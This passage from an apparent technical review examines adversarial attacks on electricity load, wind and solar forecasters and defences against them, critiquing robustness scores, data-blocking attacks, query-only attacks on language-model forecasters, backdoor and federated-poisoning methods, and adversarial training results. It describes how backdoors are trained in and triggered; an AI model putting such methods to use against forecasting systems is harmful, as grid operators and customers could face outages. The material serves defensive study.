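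This objective is harder to optimise than forecast error because generators are either on or off. In the earlier example, the operator has two 1,000 MW generators, a 3 percent reserve and an evening load of 1,080 MW. If the attack lowers the forecast to 980 MW, the operator plans for 1,009 MW and still starts both generators, so nobody loses power. Lowering the forecast by another 10 MW causes a blackout, because the operator then plans for 999 MW, leaves the second generator off and ends up 80 MW short. Between such jumps, small changes in the forecast don't change the schedule, so the gradient is little help to the attacker.

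The attacker can work around this by searching for a forecast that would be costly, such as 970 MW, and then running an ordinary targeted attack to produce it. The mirror attack on factories worked similarly. It caused less forecasting error than an untargeted attack but cost the factory more.

### Scoring an attack

The success of an untargeted attack can be measured by the rise in forecast error alone. Heinrich's team argues that one measure isn't enough for the other two groups of attacks, because an attack that misses its target can still ruin the forecast and harm the operator. The team therefore defines two scores that run from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), and combines them.

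The performance robustness score (PRS) compares the error under attack with the error on clean data. With $\hat{y}$ for the clean forecast and $\hat{y}_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacked one,

$$\text{PRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}_{\text{adv}}, y)}{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}, y)}\right),\; 1\right).$$

The deformation robustness score (DRS) measures how much closer the attack has brought the forecast to the attacker's target:

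$$\text{DRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}, y_{\text{adv}})}{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})}\right),\; 1\right).$$

For a semi-targeted attack, the distance to the target becomes the distance to the permitted band, which is zero inside it. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) combines the two:

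$$\text{TARS}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{PRS}\cdot\text{DRS}}{\beta^2\,\text{PRS} + \text{DRS}}.$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to the DRS than to the PRS. With $\beta = 1$, TARS is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. For example, a PRS of 0.9 and a DRS of 0.1 give a TARS of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5.

Suppose that an attack raises a forecaster's error from 5 to 10 percent of capacity, and reduces the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target from 20 to 16. The scores are

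$$\text{PRS} = e^{1-10/5} = e^{-1} \approx 0.37, \qquad \text{DRS} = e^{1-20/16} = e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78,$$

$$\text{TARS} = \frac{2 \times 0.37 \times 0.78}{0.37 + 0.78} \approx 0.50.$$

The attack doubled the error but covered only a fifth of the distance to its target. The two parts of the TARS are more informative than the total, because a score of 0.50 alone wouldn't show that the attack did real harm while largely failing to reach its target.

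### What the scores leave out

PRS measures the error under attack relative to the clean error, so it can favour the worse forecaster. If an attack raises one forecaster's error from 2 to 4 percent and another's from 4 to 5 percent, their scores are 0.37 and 0.78. The operator should still prefer the first, which is more accurate both with and without the attack. For the same reason, a defence that makes clean forecasts worse raises the PRS unless the error under attack grows at least in proportion.

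Another problem is that Heinrich's group calculates the scores for each window and then averages them, which can make an attack that adds less error look more damaging. Suppose that two windows start with equal errors. An attack that leaves one untouched and multiplies the error of the other by five gives scores of 1 and 0.02, with an average of 0.51. An attack that doubles the error in both windows adds only half as much error in total, but gives a lower average of 0.37.

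The semi-targeted DRS also changes abruptly at the edge of the band. If the attacker wants a forecast between 50 and 75 percent of capacity and the clean forecast is already 50.1 percent in every hour, an attack that keeps it in the band gets a DRS of 1, as if it had failed. If the clean forecast is 49.9 percent and the attack raises it to 50, the DRS is 0.

For a grid operator, though, the most important omissions are the hour, direction and consequences of an error. A day-ahead forecast that is exact for 23 hours but 500 MW too low at the evening peak has an RMSE of 102 MW. One that is 110 MW too high in every hour has an RMSE of 110 MW, so it ranks as the more damaging attack under the PRS. But the first error is about twice the 240 MW reserve in the Swiss model and could leave customers without power, while the second mostly wastes fuel.

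A partial remedy is to replace the RMSE in the formulas with another non-negative cost function. An operator could weight peak hours more heavily, penalise low load forecasts more than high ones, or use the extra cost of dispatch. Heinrich and colleagues also recommend identifying the realistic attack scenarios first and scoring each target separately, because a forecaster can resist one target and not another.

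### Other strategies

The attacks so far make small changes to the forecaster's inputs at the time of the forecast. A defence may also face attackers who withhold data, interfere with training, or can only query the forecaster.

| Strategy | What the attacker does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding data | Blocks some of the weather inputs | Forecast time |
| Query-only attack | Alters inputs using only the forecaster's answers | Forecast time |
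| Backdoor with a trigger | Manipulates training, then inserts a pattern into the inputs | Training and forecast time |
| Poisoning in federated training | Trains one participant's model on false data | Training |
| Federated backdoor tied to the clock | Falsifies training data for certain hours | Training only, with errors at those hours later |

### Withholding data

Blocking a data feed is easier than altering it in transit, which requires the attacker to intercept each message and send on a convincing replacement. Data also go missing when equipment fails, so a gap isn't proof of an attack.

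Xu and Teng studied what an attacker could do by blocking weather data from a city's load forecaster. The forecaster used six weather inputs (air pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed) along with the month, date and time, which the attacker couldn't block. If $m_i$ is 0 for a blocked input and 1 otherwise, the forecaster receives

$$z_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,c_i,$$

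where $c_i$ is the value that the operator uses to fill the gap, either zero or the historical average. The attacker knows the network's parameters and picks the inputs whose absence raises or lowers the forecast most, up to a maximum number.

Xu and Teng turned this choice into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, which a solver can solve exactly. With six inputs there are only 64 combinations, so an attacker could also try them all. The solver would be useful for a forecaster with hundreds of inputs.

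Even when the attacker could block all six inputs, the best attack usually blocked three, because blocking more would have replaced values that already shifted the forecast in the direction the attacker wanted. When the attacker aimed to lower the forecast and the operator replaced blocked values with averages, blocking consistently had more effect than altering the values. When the attacker aimed to raise the forecast, blocking had only as much effect as small alterations of about a tenth of each input's range.

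Blocking can do so much because it isn't limited to small changes. If it is 35 °C outside and the historical average is 15 °C, blocking the temperature changes the input by 20 °C, about nine times the limit in the main Swiss tests. The forecaster then leaves out much of the demand for air conditioning. The result therefore depends heavily on how the operator fills the gaps. Yesterday's temperature or a second weather provider would usually be much closer to the truth than a long-term average. (Xu and Teng also propose training the forecaster on inputs with gaps.)

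Success was measured by how far the attack moved the forecast from the clean forecast, not from the actual load. The clean forecasts were wrong by 6.07 percent on average. If a clean forecast was 6 percent too high, an attack that lowered it by about 6 percent would count as a success even though it made the forecast almost perfect.

### Query-only attacks on pretrained forecasters

A utility that buys forecasts from a service such as TimeGPT doesn't see the model's parameters, so an attacker who gains access to its account doesn't either. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed directional gradient approximation (DGA) for this case. The attacker knows neither the training data nor the future values, but can send inputs and read the forecasts.

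DGA is a targeted attack whose target $\mathcal{Y}$ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the input series. This avoids the need for the actual future values. The method works in three steps:

1. The attacker requests a forecast for the real input $X$ and another for $X + \theta$, where $\theta$ is a small random signal.
2. The attacker compares how far each forecast is from the target, and estimates the gradient for each reading $i$ as

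$$g_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}\big(f(X+\theta),\,\mathcal{Y}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f(X),\,\mathcal{Y}\big)}{\theta_i}.$$

3. The attacker changes every reading by the full budget $\varepsilon$, with signs taken from this estimate.

The estimate is crude because the numerator is the same for every reading. With one random signal, the signs of $g$ therefore either all match the signal's or are all reversed. For a linear forecaster with 96 equally important readings, using these signs would move the forecast, on average, about 8 percent as far as the best perturbation would. Chen's gradient estimation finds much better signs by probing every reading separately, but it would need 192 queries per step, compared with two for DGA.

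Liu and colleagues tested DGA with a budget of 2 percent of each dataset's mean, a lookback window of 96 steps and a horizon of 48. One of their targets was LLMTime, which writes a series as numbers and uses a general language model to continue it. The table gives the mean absolute error on hourly data from an electricity transformer.

| Forecaster | Clean data | Random noise | DGA |
|---|---|---|---|
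| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.232 |
| LLMTime with LLaMa 2 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Time-LLM | 0.202 | 0.231 | 0.248 |
| TimeGPT | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |

DGA raised the error of the GPT-4 forecaster by 15 percent, compared with 5 percent for random noise of the same size. It raised TimeGPT's error by only 3 percent. For Time-LLM, noise raised the error by more than half as much as DGA did, and by more than DGA when measured by mean squared error. These results suggest that some pretrained forecasters are sensitive to small changes in their input, and that two queries help an attacker somewhat. They don't show how such forecasters would perform against an attacker who sends hundreds of queries, and newer language models have since replaced the ones tested.

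Ma and colleagues later ran DGA against three time-series language models on three datasets, and error rose clearly on all of them. They made sure the attacks succeeded before testing a defence, so their results don't show how often DGA fails.

### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. *BadTime* assumes that a utility sends its data and model design to an outside company for training, and that the attacker controls the company's platform. After deployment, the attacker also needs access to a few inputs, such as the readings from one or two smart meters, to insert the trigger.

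During training, the attacker inserts the trigger into a share of the examples and replaces the correct answer for one variable with a chosen pattern, such as a hump. The training objective then combines three errors:

- the ordinary forecasting error on clean examples;
- the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern on triggered examples;
- the forecasting error for all the other variables on triggered examples, so that nothing else looks wrong.

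The attacker gives the second error its own weight, because a small share of triggered examples would otherwise have little influence on the model. Every few rounds, the attacker adjusts the trigger to suit the partly trained model. The trigger starts as a piece of real data, and penalties discourage abrupt jumps and values outside the variable's historical range.

On data from 321 electricity customers, the trigger changed 28 of the 30,816 values in each input window. Averaged over six forecasters, the mean absolute distance between the forecast and the attacker's target series fell from 0.77 without a backdoor to 0.26 when the backdoor was triggered. Across all seven datasets, the backdoor raised the error on clean data by only 0.7 percent, so a utility that checks the model's accuracy before accepting it would probably miss the backdoor. Two anomaly detectors flagged triggered windows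 about as often as clean ones.

The comparison with BackTime, an earlier backdoor, favours the new attack because BackTime was designed for horizons of up to 12 steps and these tests used 96. BackTime left the forecast at an average distance of 0.67, against 0.29 for the new attack. The new attack still had a clear effect at 720 steps. *BadTime* also describes a method, TDBA, in which the trigger determines where in the forecast the false pattern appears, so the attacker can choose the hour of the error.

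A utility can weaken the backdoor by training the delivered model further on clean data. In tests with one forecaster on three datasets, retraining on 5 percent of the training data removed 18 to 52 percent of the backdoor's effect. Retraining on half of the data removed 86 to 95 percent, but this repeats much of the work the utility paid for. A utility that trains its own models avoids this attacker but is still exposed to one who corrupts the data before the utility receives them.

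### Manipulated participants in federated training

Households may not want to share detailed consumption data, because these can reveal when people are at home. In federated learning, each household trains a model on its own data and sends only the parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters of the $N$ participants and sends the result back:

$$w_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i.$$

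One manipulated participant therefore affects everyone's forecasts. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, measured this effect with half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes. They paired the homes and manipulated one in each pair. The attacker trained a small network to produce changes that maximise the error of a substitute forecaster, then added these changes to the manipulated home's training data.

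At its largest strength, the attack raised the other household's forecast error by 131 percent for solar output and 46 percent for load, compared with 41 and 20 percent for random noise with the same limit. The researchers suggest that solar forecasts are affected more because solar output is similar from house to house, so a false pattern learned in one home carries over easily to another.

These results come from a stress test. In a group of two homes, the attacker supplies half of the average. When the researchers put five homes in each group, the rise in solar error fell to 35 percent and the rise in load error to 1 percent. At its largest strength, the attack could change normalised data by up to 0.9. If the data run from 0 to 1, that is almost the full range, so the altered data could show strong solar output at midnight. The attack also works only if households use the shared model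 unchanged. When each household trained its copy further on its own data, its solar error was slightly lower than without any attack.

The results for net consumption (load minus solar output) suggest that chance also affects the error, which rose by 49 percent at a strength of 0.6 but by only 27 percent at 0.9.

Sievers and colleagues also tested a backdoor that needs no action at forecast time. The attacker falsifies only the training data for 10:30 to 12:30, and the time of day acts as the trigger. The other household's solar forecast error rose by 48 percent in those two hours, but also by 25 percent during the rest of the day, so the attack was neither precise nor well hidden. For load forecasts, the learned changes raised the error in the chosen hours by 9 percent, while random noise raised it by 14 percent.

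### Why the effect sizes can't be ranked

The figures of 131 percent for poisoning and 15 percent for DGA don't show that poisoning is more dangerous, because the attackers in the studies have different powers and the figures measure different things.

| Study | What limits the attacker | What the main figures compare |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 °F on each temperature | Percentage error with and without the attack |
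| Heinrich and colleagues | About 0.5 m/s on each wind speed | RMSE in percent of installed capacity, with and without the attack |
| Xu and Teng | The number of blocked weather inputs | The attacked forecast with the clean forecast |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 percent of the dataset's mean | Mean absolute error under the attack, under noise and on clean data |
| *BadTime* | 28 altered values per window, plus control of training | The forecast's distance from the attacker's series with that of an older attack |
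| Sievers and colleagues | Up to 0.9 on normalised training data | Other households' error with and without the attack |

The same numerical budget can allow very different changes, depending on how the data are scaled. Heinrich's group set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 standard deviations of wind speed, or about 0.5 m/s. If wind speeds between 0 and 25 m/s were instead rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.15 would allow a change of 3.75 m/s. The group also checked its budget against a real turbine's power curve, and found that a change of about 0.5 m/s should never alter the turbine's output by more than 10 percent of its rated power. Few other studies tie their budgets to a physical effect in this way.

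The percentage by which an attack raises a forecast error depends on the size of the error before the attack. Adding 120 MW raises an error of 60 MW by 200 percent, but an error of 600 MW by only 20 percent. The percentage also depends on the error measure, since doubling the RMSE raises the mean squared error by 300 percent. Wind forecasters usually report errors as a share of installed capacity. If a wind farm produces a fifth of its capacity on average, an error of 5 percent of capacity is a quarter of its average output.

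The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Without a test of random noise, readers can't tell whether a forecaster is vulnerable to carefully designed attacks or just sensitive to bad data. INTARG compares one attack with another but omits the error on clean data, so its figures don't show how much either attack increases the error. Comparisons within a single study, with the same data, attack budget and measure, are therefore much safer than comparisons across studies.

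### What a comparable report would state

A grid operator could compare two studies if both stated the following:

- which inputs the attacker can change, by how much in physical units, and whether each time step keeps one false value across all windows;
- what the attacker knows, how many queries the attack takes, and whether it uses actual future values;
- for attacks on training, the share of the data or participants under the attacker's control;
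- the error against actual values on clean data, under random noise of the same size and under attack, in megawatts as well as in percent;
- the direction of the error at each hour and, for a targeted attack, the distance to the target before and after;
- how much the results vary between windows and between repeated training runs;
- the extra cost and the customers disconnected, compared with a schedule based on clean forecasts.

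With invented numbers, such a result might read: "The attacker changed each temperature forecast by at most 2 °C, using 500 queries and no future data. This raised the RMSE of the day-ahead load forecast from 120 to 310 MW. Random changes of the same size raised it to 135 MW. At the evening peak, the forecast was on average 280 MW too low." An operator with a reserve of 240 MW could see from this that the attack matters, but could not be sure of it from a TARS of 0.50 or a 158 percent rise in RMSE.

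## Does adversarial training work for forecasters as it does for images?

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs perturbed to maximise its current error. It is the best-established defence in image recognition, so it is a natural first test of the claim that image defences transfer poorly to forecasters. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a version of that claim for wind power in *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*. They write that adversarial training often defends poorly against a range of perturbation strengths and can reduce accuracy on clean data. They also say their own defence outperforms it, but they report no results for an adversarially trained forecaster.

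The claim that adversarial training works less well for forecasters than for images has better support in the wind experiments of Heinrich and colleagues, where it did little for an LSTM that forecasts single wind farms. The same experiments also provide the best evidence against the claim, because adversarial training greatly helped a CNN that uses weather maps as input.

### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the smallest average error on historical data. Adversarial training looks for those that give the smallest average error under the worst permitted perturbation:

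$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the training data and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted perturbations. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it with PGD. The loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of input windows and the actual values that followed them.
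2. Keep the parameters fixed and run PGD on each window to raise the forecast error.
3. Compare the forecasts for the perturbed windows with the actual values.
4. Update the parameters to reduce that error.
5. Move to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones fit the old parameters.

For a linear forecaster, the inner problem has an exact answer. If the forecast is wrong by $e$ on clean data, the worst squared error is

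$$\Big(|e| + \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2,$$

so adversarial training favours small coefficients as well as small errors. The two-hour example forecaster has coefficients of −0.4 and 1.3, and a limit of 100 MW on each reading adds up to 170 MW to its error. A simpler forecaster that repeats the latest load has one coefficient of 1, so the same attack adds 100 MW.

Suppose the original forecaster has an error of 100 MW on clean data and the simpler one has an error of 150 MW. Under attack, these rise to 270 and 250 MW, so adversarial training would select the simpler forecaster, adding 50 MW to the error on clean data. If the attacker could change each reading by at most 50 MW, the errors would be 185 and 200 MW, and the original forecaster would be better even under attack. The right trade-off therefore depends on how strong an attack the operator expects.

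### What it achieves on images

Mądry's group tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary network classified 95.2 percent of clean photographs correctly, but 3.5 percent when they were attacked with PGD. After adversarial training, the network classified 87.3 percent correctly when clean and 45.8 percent when attacked.

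Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Laws and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a much larger network with many artificially generated images. Its accuracy was about 94 percent on clean photographs and 74 percent under a standard set of strong attacks. The record in 2026 should be at least that high. The attacks still lowered the network's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so adversarial training is only a partial defence for images too.

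Results for forecasters and image classifiers can't be compared directly because forecasters don't have an accuracy percentage. The closest equivalents are how much error an attack adds before and after adversarial training, and how much error the training adds on clean data.

### Two wind forecasters

Heinrich's group trained and attacked both forecasters with 100 steps of untargeted PGD and a budget of about 0.5 m/s of wind speed. They trained only on perturbed examples.

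The LSTM predicts a wind farm's output for the next eight hours from wind-speed forecasts for those hours and the farm's measured output over the past 12. The researchers trained one for each of ten Australian farms. The CNN is a ResNet-34, which was designed for image recognition. It estimates wind generation across Germany for each hour from five hourly weather maps of 100 × 85 points. The researchers trained eight copies on different periods between 2019 and 2021.

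The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Forecaster | Training | Clean data | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, weather maps | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| CNN, weather maps | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| LSTM, single farms | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| LSTM, single farms | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

For the CNN, adversarial training cut the error that the attack adds from 40.94 to 1.55 percentage points, a 96 percent reduction. For the LSTM, it cut the added error from 2.40 to 1.75 points, or 27 percent. The LSTM's error under attack fell by only 0.31 points, while its error on clean data rose by 0.34 points.

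If an operator's losses were proportional to the RMSE, adversarial training of the CNN would break even once attacks affected 2.5 percent of forecasts, or about nine days a year. For the LSTM, attacks would have to affect more than half of all forecasts.

### Does input size explain the difference?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN is more vulnerable because it has far more inputs. It uses 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts, whereas the LSTM uses eight for its whole forecast. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes to the inputs add up. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs, because the two forecasters differ in many other ways.

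| | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 34-layer image network | Two small LSTM layers of 32 units each |
| Area | All of Germany | One Australian wind farm |
| Training data per model | About 5 months | 16.5 months |
| RMSE on clean data | 5.24% | 12.90% |
| Inputs the attacker couldn't alter | None | 12 hours of measured output |

The last row may matter a great deal, because the attacker could alter only wind speeds and so the LSTM always received some genuine data. A better test would run the same CNN on coarser and coarser maps, with the same data and budget.

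Another possible explanation is that most of the CNN's reaction to the attack was a learned mistake, which adversarial training could remove. The attack raised the CNN's error by 41 points, about four times the 10 points it could have added to the error of a forecaster that followed the turbine's power curve.

The LSTM's error rose by 2.4 points, well within the physical limit. Much of this rise may be the correct response to a different wind speed, which training should not remove. In one example, the LSTM's forecast closely matched the attacker's target only when the researchers raised the budget to 20 times its normal size, or roughly 10 m/s. The false wind speeds then often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as they would in real weather. The LSTM result is weak evidence that adversarial training transfers poorly, because this forecaster had little wrong with it to begin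 with.

A forecaster with few inputs can still fail badly if an attacker can change each of them a lot. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked an LSTM that predicts a household's daily electricity use from the previous day's meter data. FGSM and the basic iterative method raised its RMSE by 54 to 499 percent. The perturbation budgets were large, from 5 to 25 percent of each variable's range.

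### Did the attacks target the trained model?

A fair test of a defence uses new perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model. Resistance to perturbations computed before that training shows only that the old attack no longer works.

Krishan and colleagues computed adversarial examples at several strengths, added them to the training data and trained the forecaster on the extended set, rather than following the full training loop. They don't say whether they computed new attacks against the resulting forecaster. The table gives the RMSE on data rescaled from 0 to 1. For the ordinary forecaster, the RMSE under attack is an average over five attack strengths.

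| Attack | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.076 | 0.241 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.076 | 0.291 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

Adversarial training greatly reduces error under attack, but by 67 percent rather than the 72 percent reported in the abstract. The higher figure matches a comparison between the error under attack before training (0.291) and the error on clean data afterwards (0.080).

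The forecaster's own error also looks odd. It rose from 0.076 to 0.318 when the window grew from one day to three, although the longer window contains everything in the shorter one. Krishan's group partly attributes this to the LSTM's difficulty with long sequences, but three days is a very short sequence. The rise may instead come from a problem with the data or the training.

*FEMUS-Nowcast* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more complete recovery. Its CNN estimates a solar installation's current output, not its future output, from a 64 × 64 pixel photograph of the sky. Operators can use such estimates to follow passing clouds. FGSM and PGD examples made up 20 percent of the training data. The table gives the RMSE in kilowatts for the largest budget, $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

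| Sunny days | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.411 | 0.389 |
| FGSM | 3.278 | 0.434 |
| PGD | 2.425 | 0.434 |

These averages understate the effect on the attacked images because the researchers attacked only 30 percent of the test data. If the error on the other 70 percent was unchanged, FGSM raised the error on the attacked images to about 5.9 kilowatts with ordinary training and 0.52 with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's error without an attack was 0.389, a quarter lower than 0.52, so the attack still had some effect.

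The results for cloudy days are harder to believe, because all three attacks reduced the error they were designed to increase. The trained model had an error of 3.05 kilowatts on clean images and between 2.86 and 3.04 under the FGSM, PGD and mixed attacks.

One possible cause is that the perturbations contained clues about the actual output. FGSM and PGD use that output to determine whether to push the estimate up or down, so each perturbation partly reveals whether the estimate was already too high or too low. A model trained on the perturbed images can learn to use these clues, which image researchers call label leaking. Using them wouldn't help against a real attacker, who doesn't know the actual output.

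The testing procedure raises more doubts. The published algorithm tests all models on the same sets of attacked images, with no step that generates new attacks against the trained model. It also takes the adversarial training examples from the test set, although according to the text they came from the training data. If the experiments followed this algorithm, the results don't show how the model would perform on new images.

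PGD may have been too weak as well. It did less damage than FGSM at every budget, even though it takes many steps towards the same goal. Tusher and colleagues' image-quality scores show that PGD changed the images less than FGSM did, so it apparently didn't use its full budget. They instead attribute the weaker damage to their small budgets.

Heinrich and colleagues computed an adversarial example from every test sample, but their untargeted attack also missed the worst case for the trained CNN. An untargeted attack is supposed to find the largest possible error. Yet the CNN's performance score (PRS), which is lower when an attack does more damage, was 0.82 under the untargeted attack and between 0.61 and 0.66 under five of the eight targeted and semi-targeted attacks.

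It may have failed to do so because it pushes each forecast further in the direction it is already wrong, even if the other direction would do more damage. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an error about 1.5 times the clean one, so the trained CNN's worst error is probably closer to 9 percent than to the reported 7.77, still far below the ordinary CNN's 46 percent.

### Attacks unlike those in training

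An image network trained to resist one attack can still fail completely against another. A network that Mądry's group trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1 percent of photographs correctly under FGSM attacks but none under PGD attacks.

Forecasters have done better in the few tests available. Heinrich's group trained the CNN only on untargeted attacks, but it also became much more resistant to targeted ones. Its TARS rose from at most 0.10 to between 0.46 and 0.79, although the targeted attack still worked on some individual forecasts. This is a limited test, however, because all the attacks used PGD with the same budget.

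Tusher and colleagues tested their adversarially trained solar model on two attacks they had not used in training, the basic iterative method and its momentum variant. On sunny days, the RMSE rose from 0.389 kilowatts to 0.543 under the first and 0.472 under the second. If they again attacked 30 percent of the images, the error on those images under the basic iterative method would have been about 0.79 kilowatts, twice the clean error. But the paper describes the same steps for that method as for PGD, so this was hardly a test against a new attack.

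Min and colleagues give the clearest evidence on perturbation strength, though they trained a denoiser rather than the forecaster. The denoiser is a network that tries to restore attacked inputs before they reach the forecaster, an unchanged LSTM. They trained one version on a single strength, $\varepsilon = 0.12$, and another on strengths that rose gradually to 0.21. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of wind power forecasts for one turbine under the momentum attack.

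| Strength of attack | No defence | Denoiser trained at 0.12 | Denoiser trained at rising strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.93 | 14.04 | 13.33 |
| 0.06 | 22.03 | 14.93 | 14.45 |
| 0.12 | 31.28 | 15.23 | 15.31 |
| 0.16 | 39.56 | 22.46 | 16.58 |
| 0.21 | 49.05 | 29.11 | 18.68 |

The denoiser trained at one attack strength worked well up to that strength and much less well above it. Training on more strengths did not always help. At a strength of 0.21, a version trained in eight rounds had an error of 22.34 percent, compared with 18.68 percent for the version trained in five. Min's group suspects overfitting.

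The denoiser was less effective against black-box attacks, which used perturbations computed on a substitute network. At 0.21, the black-box attack did less damage to the undefended forecaster than the white-box attack, raising its error to 33.82 percent. But the denoiser reduced that error only to 24.42 percent, compared with 18.68 percent under the white-box attack. It removed 45 percent of the error that the black-box attack added and 84 percent of the error that the white-box attack added. Against the weakest black-box attack, it raised the error from 13.76 to 14.29 percent.

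The denoiser had apparently learned patterns specific to attacks on one network. An adversarially trained forecaster could have the same problem, but Min and colleagues didn't test one.

Adversarial training also can't be expected to stop attacks that don't resemble small perturbations, such as blocked weather feeds and backdoors. None of the five studies measures these limits, but both follow from what the training covers.

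### More robust or just more accurate?

An adversarially trained forecaster may do better under attack only because it has become more accurate in general. Anand and Pappas report figures that can be used to check this for a deep state space model, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next, much like an LSTM, but updates it with linear equations. They first trained the model on clean data, then trained it further on attacked inputs paired with the correct future values. The attacks had to stay below a detector's alarm threshold.

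Anand and Pappas give the error under attack for their electricity data only after adversarial training, so the effect of that training on robustness is unknown for this data. For three other datasets, they give the error both before and after. The table shows the mean absolute error in each dataset's own units.

| Data | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
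| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| Births in the United States | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

After adversarial training, the error under attack fell on all three datasets, but mostly for reasons other than greater robustness. On the river data, the forecaster became much more accurate overall, but the error added by the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75. On the births data, the attack had almost no effect before or after training. Training clearly reduced the added error only on the traffic data, where it fell by just 8 percent.

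Anand and Pappas also claim that training against attacks limited by a detector works about 10 percent better than training against attacks limited by size. They base this on the electricity forecaster's error divided by the size of the attack, which was 0.35 after training with one type of detector and 0.39 after training with the size limit. However, they tested each version against a different attack. Across their three trained forecasters, this ratio falls steadily as the attacks get larger, so the lower value may just reflect a larger attack. The forecaster they rate as more robust had the larger absolute error under attack, 225 compared with 154.

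### The cost in everyday accuracy

All five studies report errors on clean data, and four of them trained the forecaster itself on attacked inputs. The table covers their power data.

| Forecaster | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN for German wind | 5.24% of capacity | 6.22% | +19% |
| LSTM for wind farms | 12.90% of capacity | 13.24% | +3% |
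| Household load, iterative attack | 0.076 | 0.080 | +5% |
| Household load, FGSM | 0.076 | 0.076 | about 0 |
| Solar output, sunny days | 0.411 kW | 0.389 kW | −5% |
| Solar output, cloudy days | 3.044 kW | 3.047 kW | about 0 |
| One customer's load | 48.2 kW | 46.2 to 46.4 kW | −4% |

The trade-off therefore occurs in some cases but not all. Anand and Pappas attribute their improvement to less overfitting. Further training on clean data might have produced the same gain, but they don't report that comparison.

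The CNN lost the most accuracy on clean data but also gained the most protection. Heinrich's group trained it only on perturbed examples, whereas Krishan's and Tusher's groups also used clean ones. Including clean examples may have helped preserve accuracy on clean data, but those two studies tested robustness less thoroughly, so it is hard to tell how much it reduced protection.

Image classifiers can lose more accuracy than forecasters, as the drop from 95.2 to 87.3 percent in Mądry's tests shows, but even a small loss can matter to a grid operator because forecasts are already accurate and people use them every day. On a wind fleet of 60 gigawatts, an extra error of 0.98 percent of capacity is almost 590 MW. In the Swiss experiment, the MAPE of the best and worst networks differed by only 0.17 percentage points. A 19 percent rise would take the best network's error from 1.51 to about 1.79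 percent, higher than that of the worst network.

### Training against the wrong perturbations

Adversarial training protects against the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$, so a badly chosen set can sacrifice accuracy to defend against attacks that can't happen. In the linear example with a limit of 100 MW, training on separate perturbations for every window favoured the forecaster that repeats the latest load. But if the attacker wants to push every forecast up and each reading must have the same false value in every window, the attack adds about 90 MW to the original forecaster's error and 100 MW to the simpler one's. Their worst-case errors are then 190 MW for the original and 250 MW for the simpler one. By switching to the simpler forecaster, the operator would have lost everyday accuracy and become more vulnerable to this attack.

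For real forecasters, this risk is still mostly theoretical. None of the five studies trains on temporally unified perturbations, and none compares a uniform budget with separate limits for each kind of input. Most of the evidence that such choices matter comes from the malware, botnet and spam classifiers described earlier.

A related risk is that the attack used in training is too weak for the forecaster to learn much from it. Anand and Pappas provide some measurements of this. They designed an attack that scales the whole input window up or down by an amount calculated to keep the forecast error just below the alarm threshold. The attacker needs no access to the forecaster but must know the threshold and the actual future values.

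On the births data, the scaling attack raised the ordinary forecaster's error from 379 to 922, while PGD left it at about 380. On the traffic data, the error was 0.261 under scaling and 0.069 under PGD. Training on PGD examples that hardly change the forecast is unlikely to prepare a forecaster for the scaling attack, but Anand and Pappas didn't test the adversarially trained forecasters against it.

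### Retraining large models

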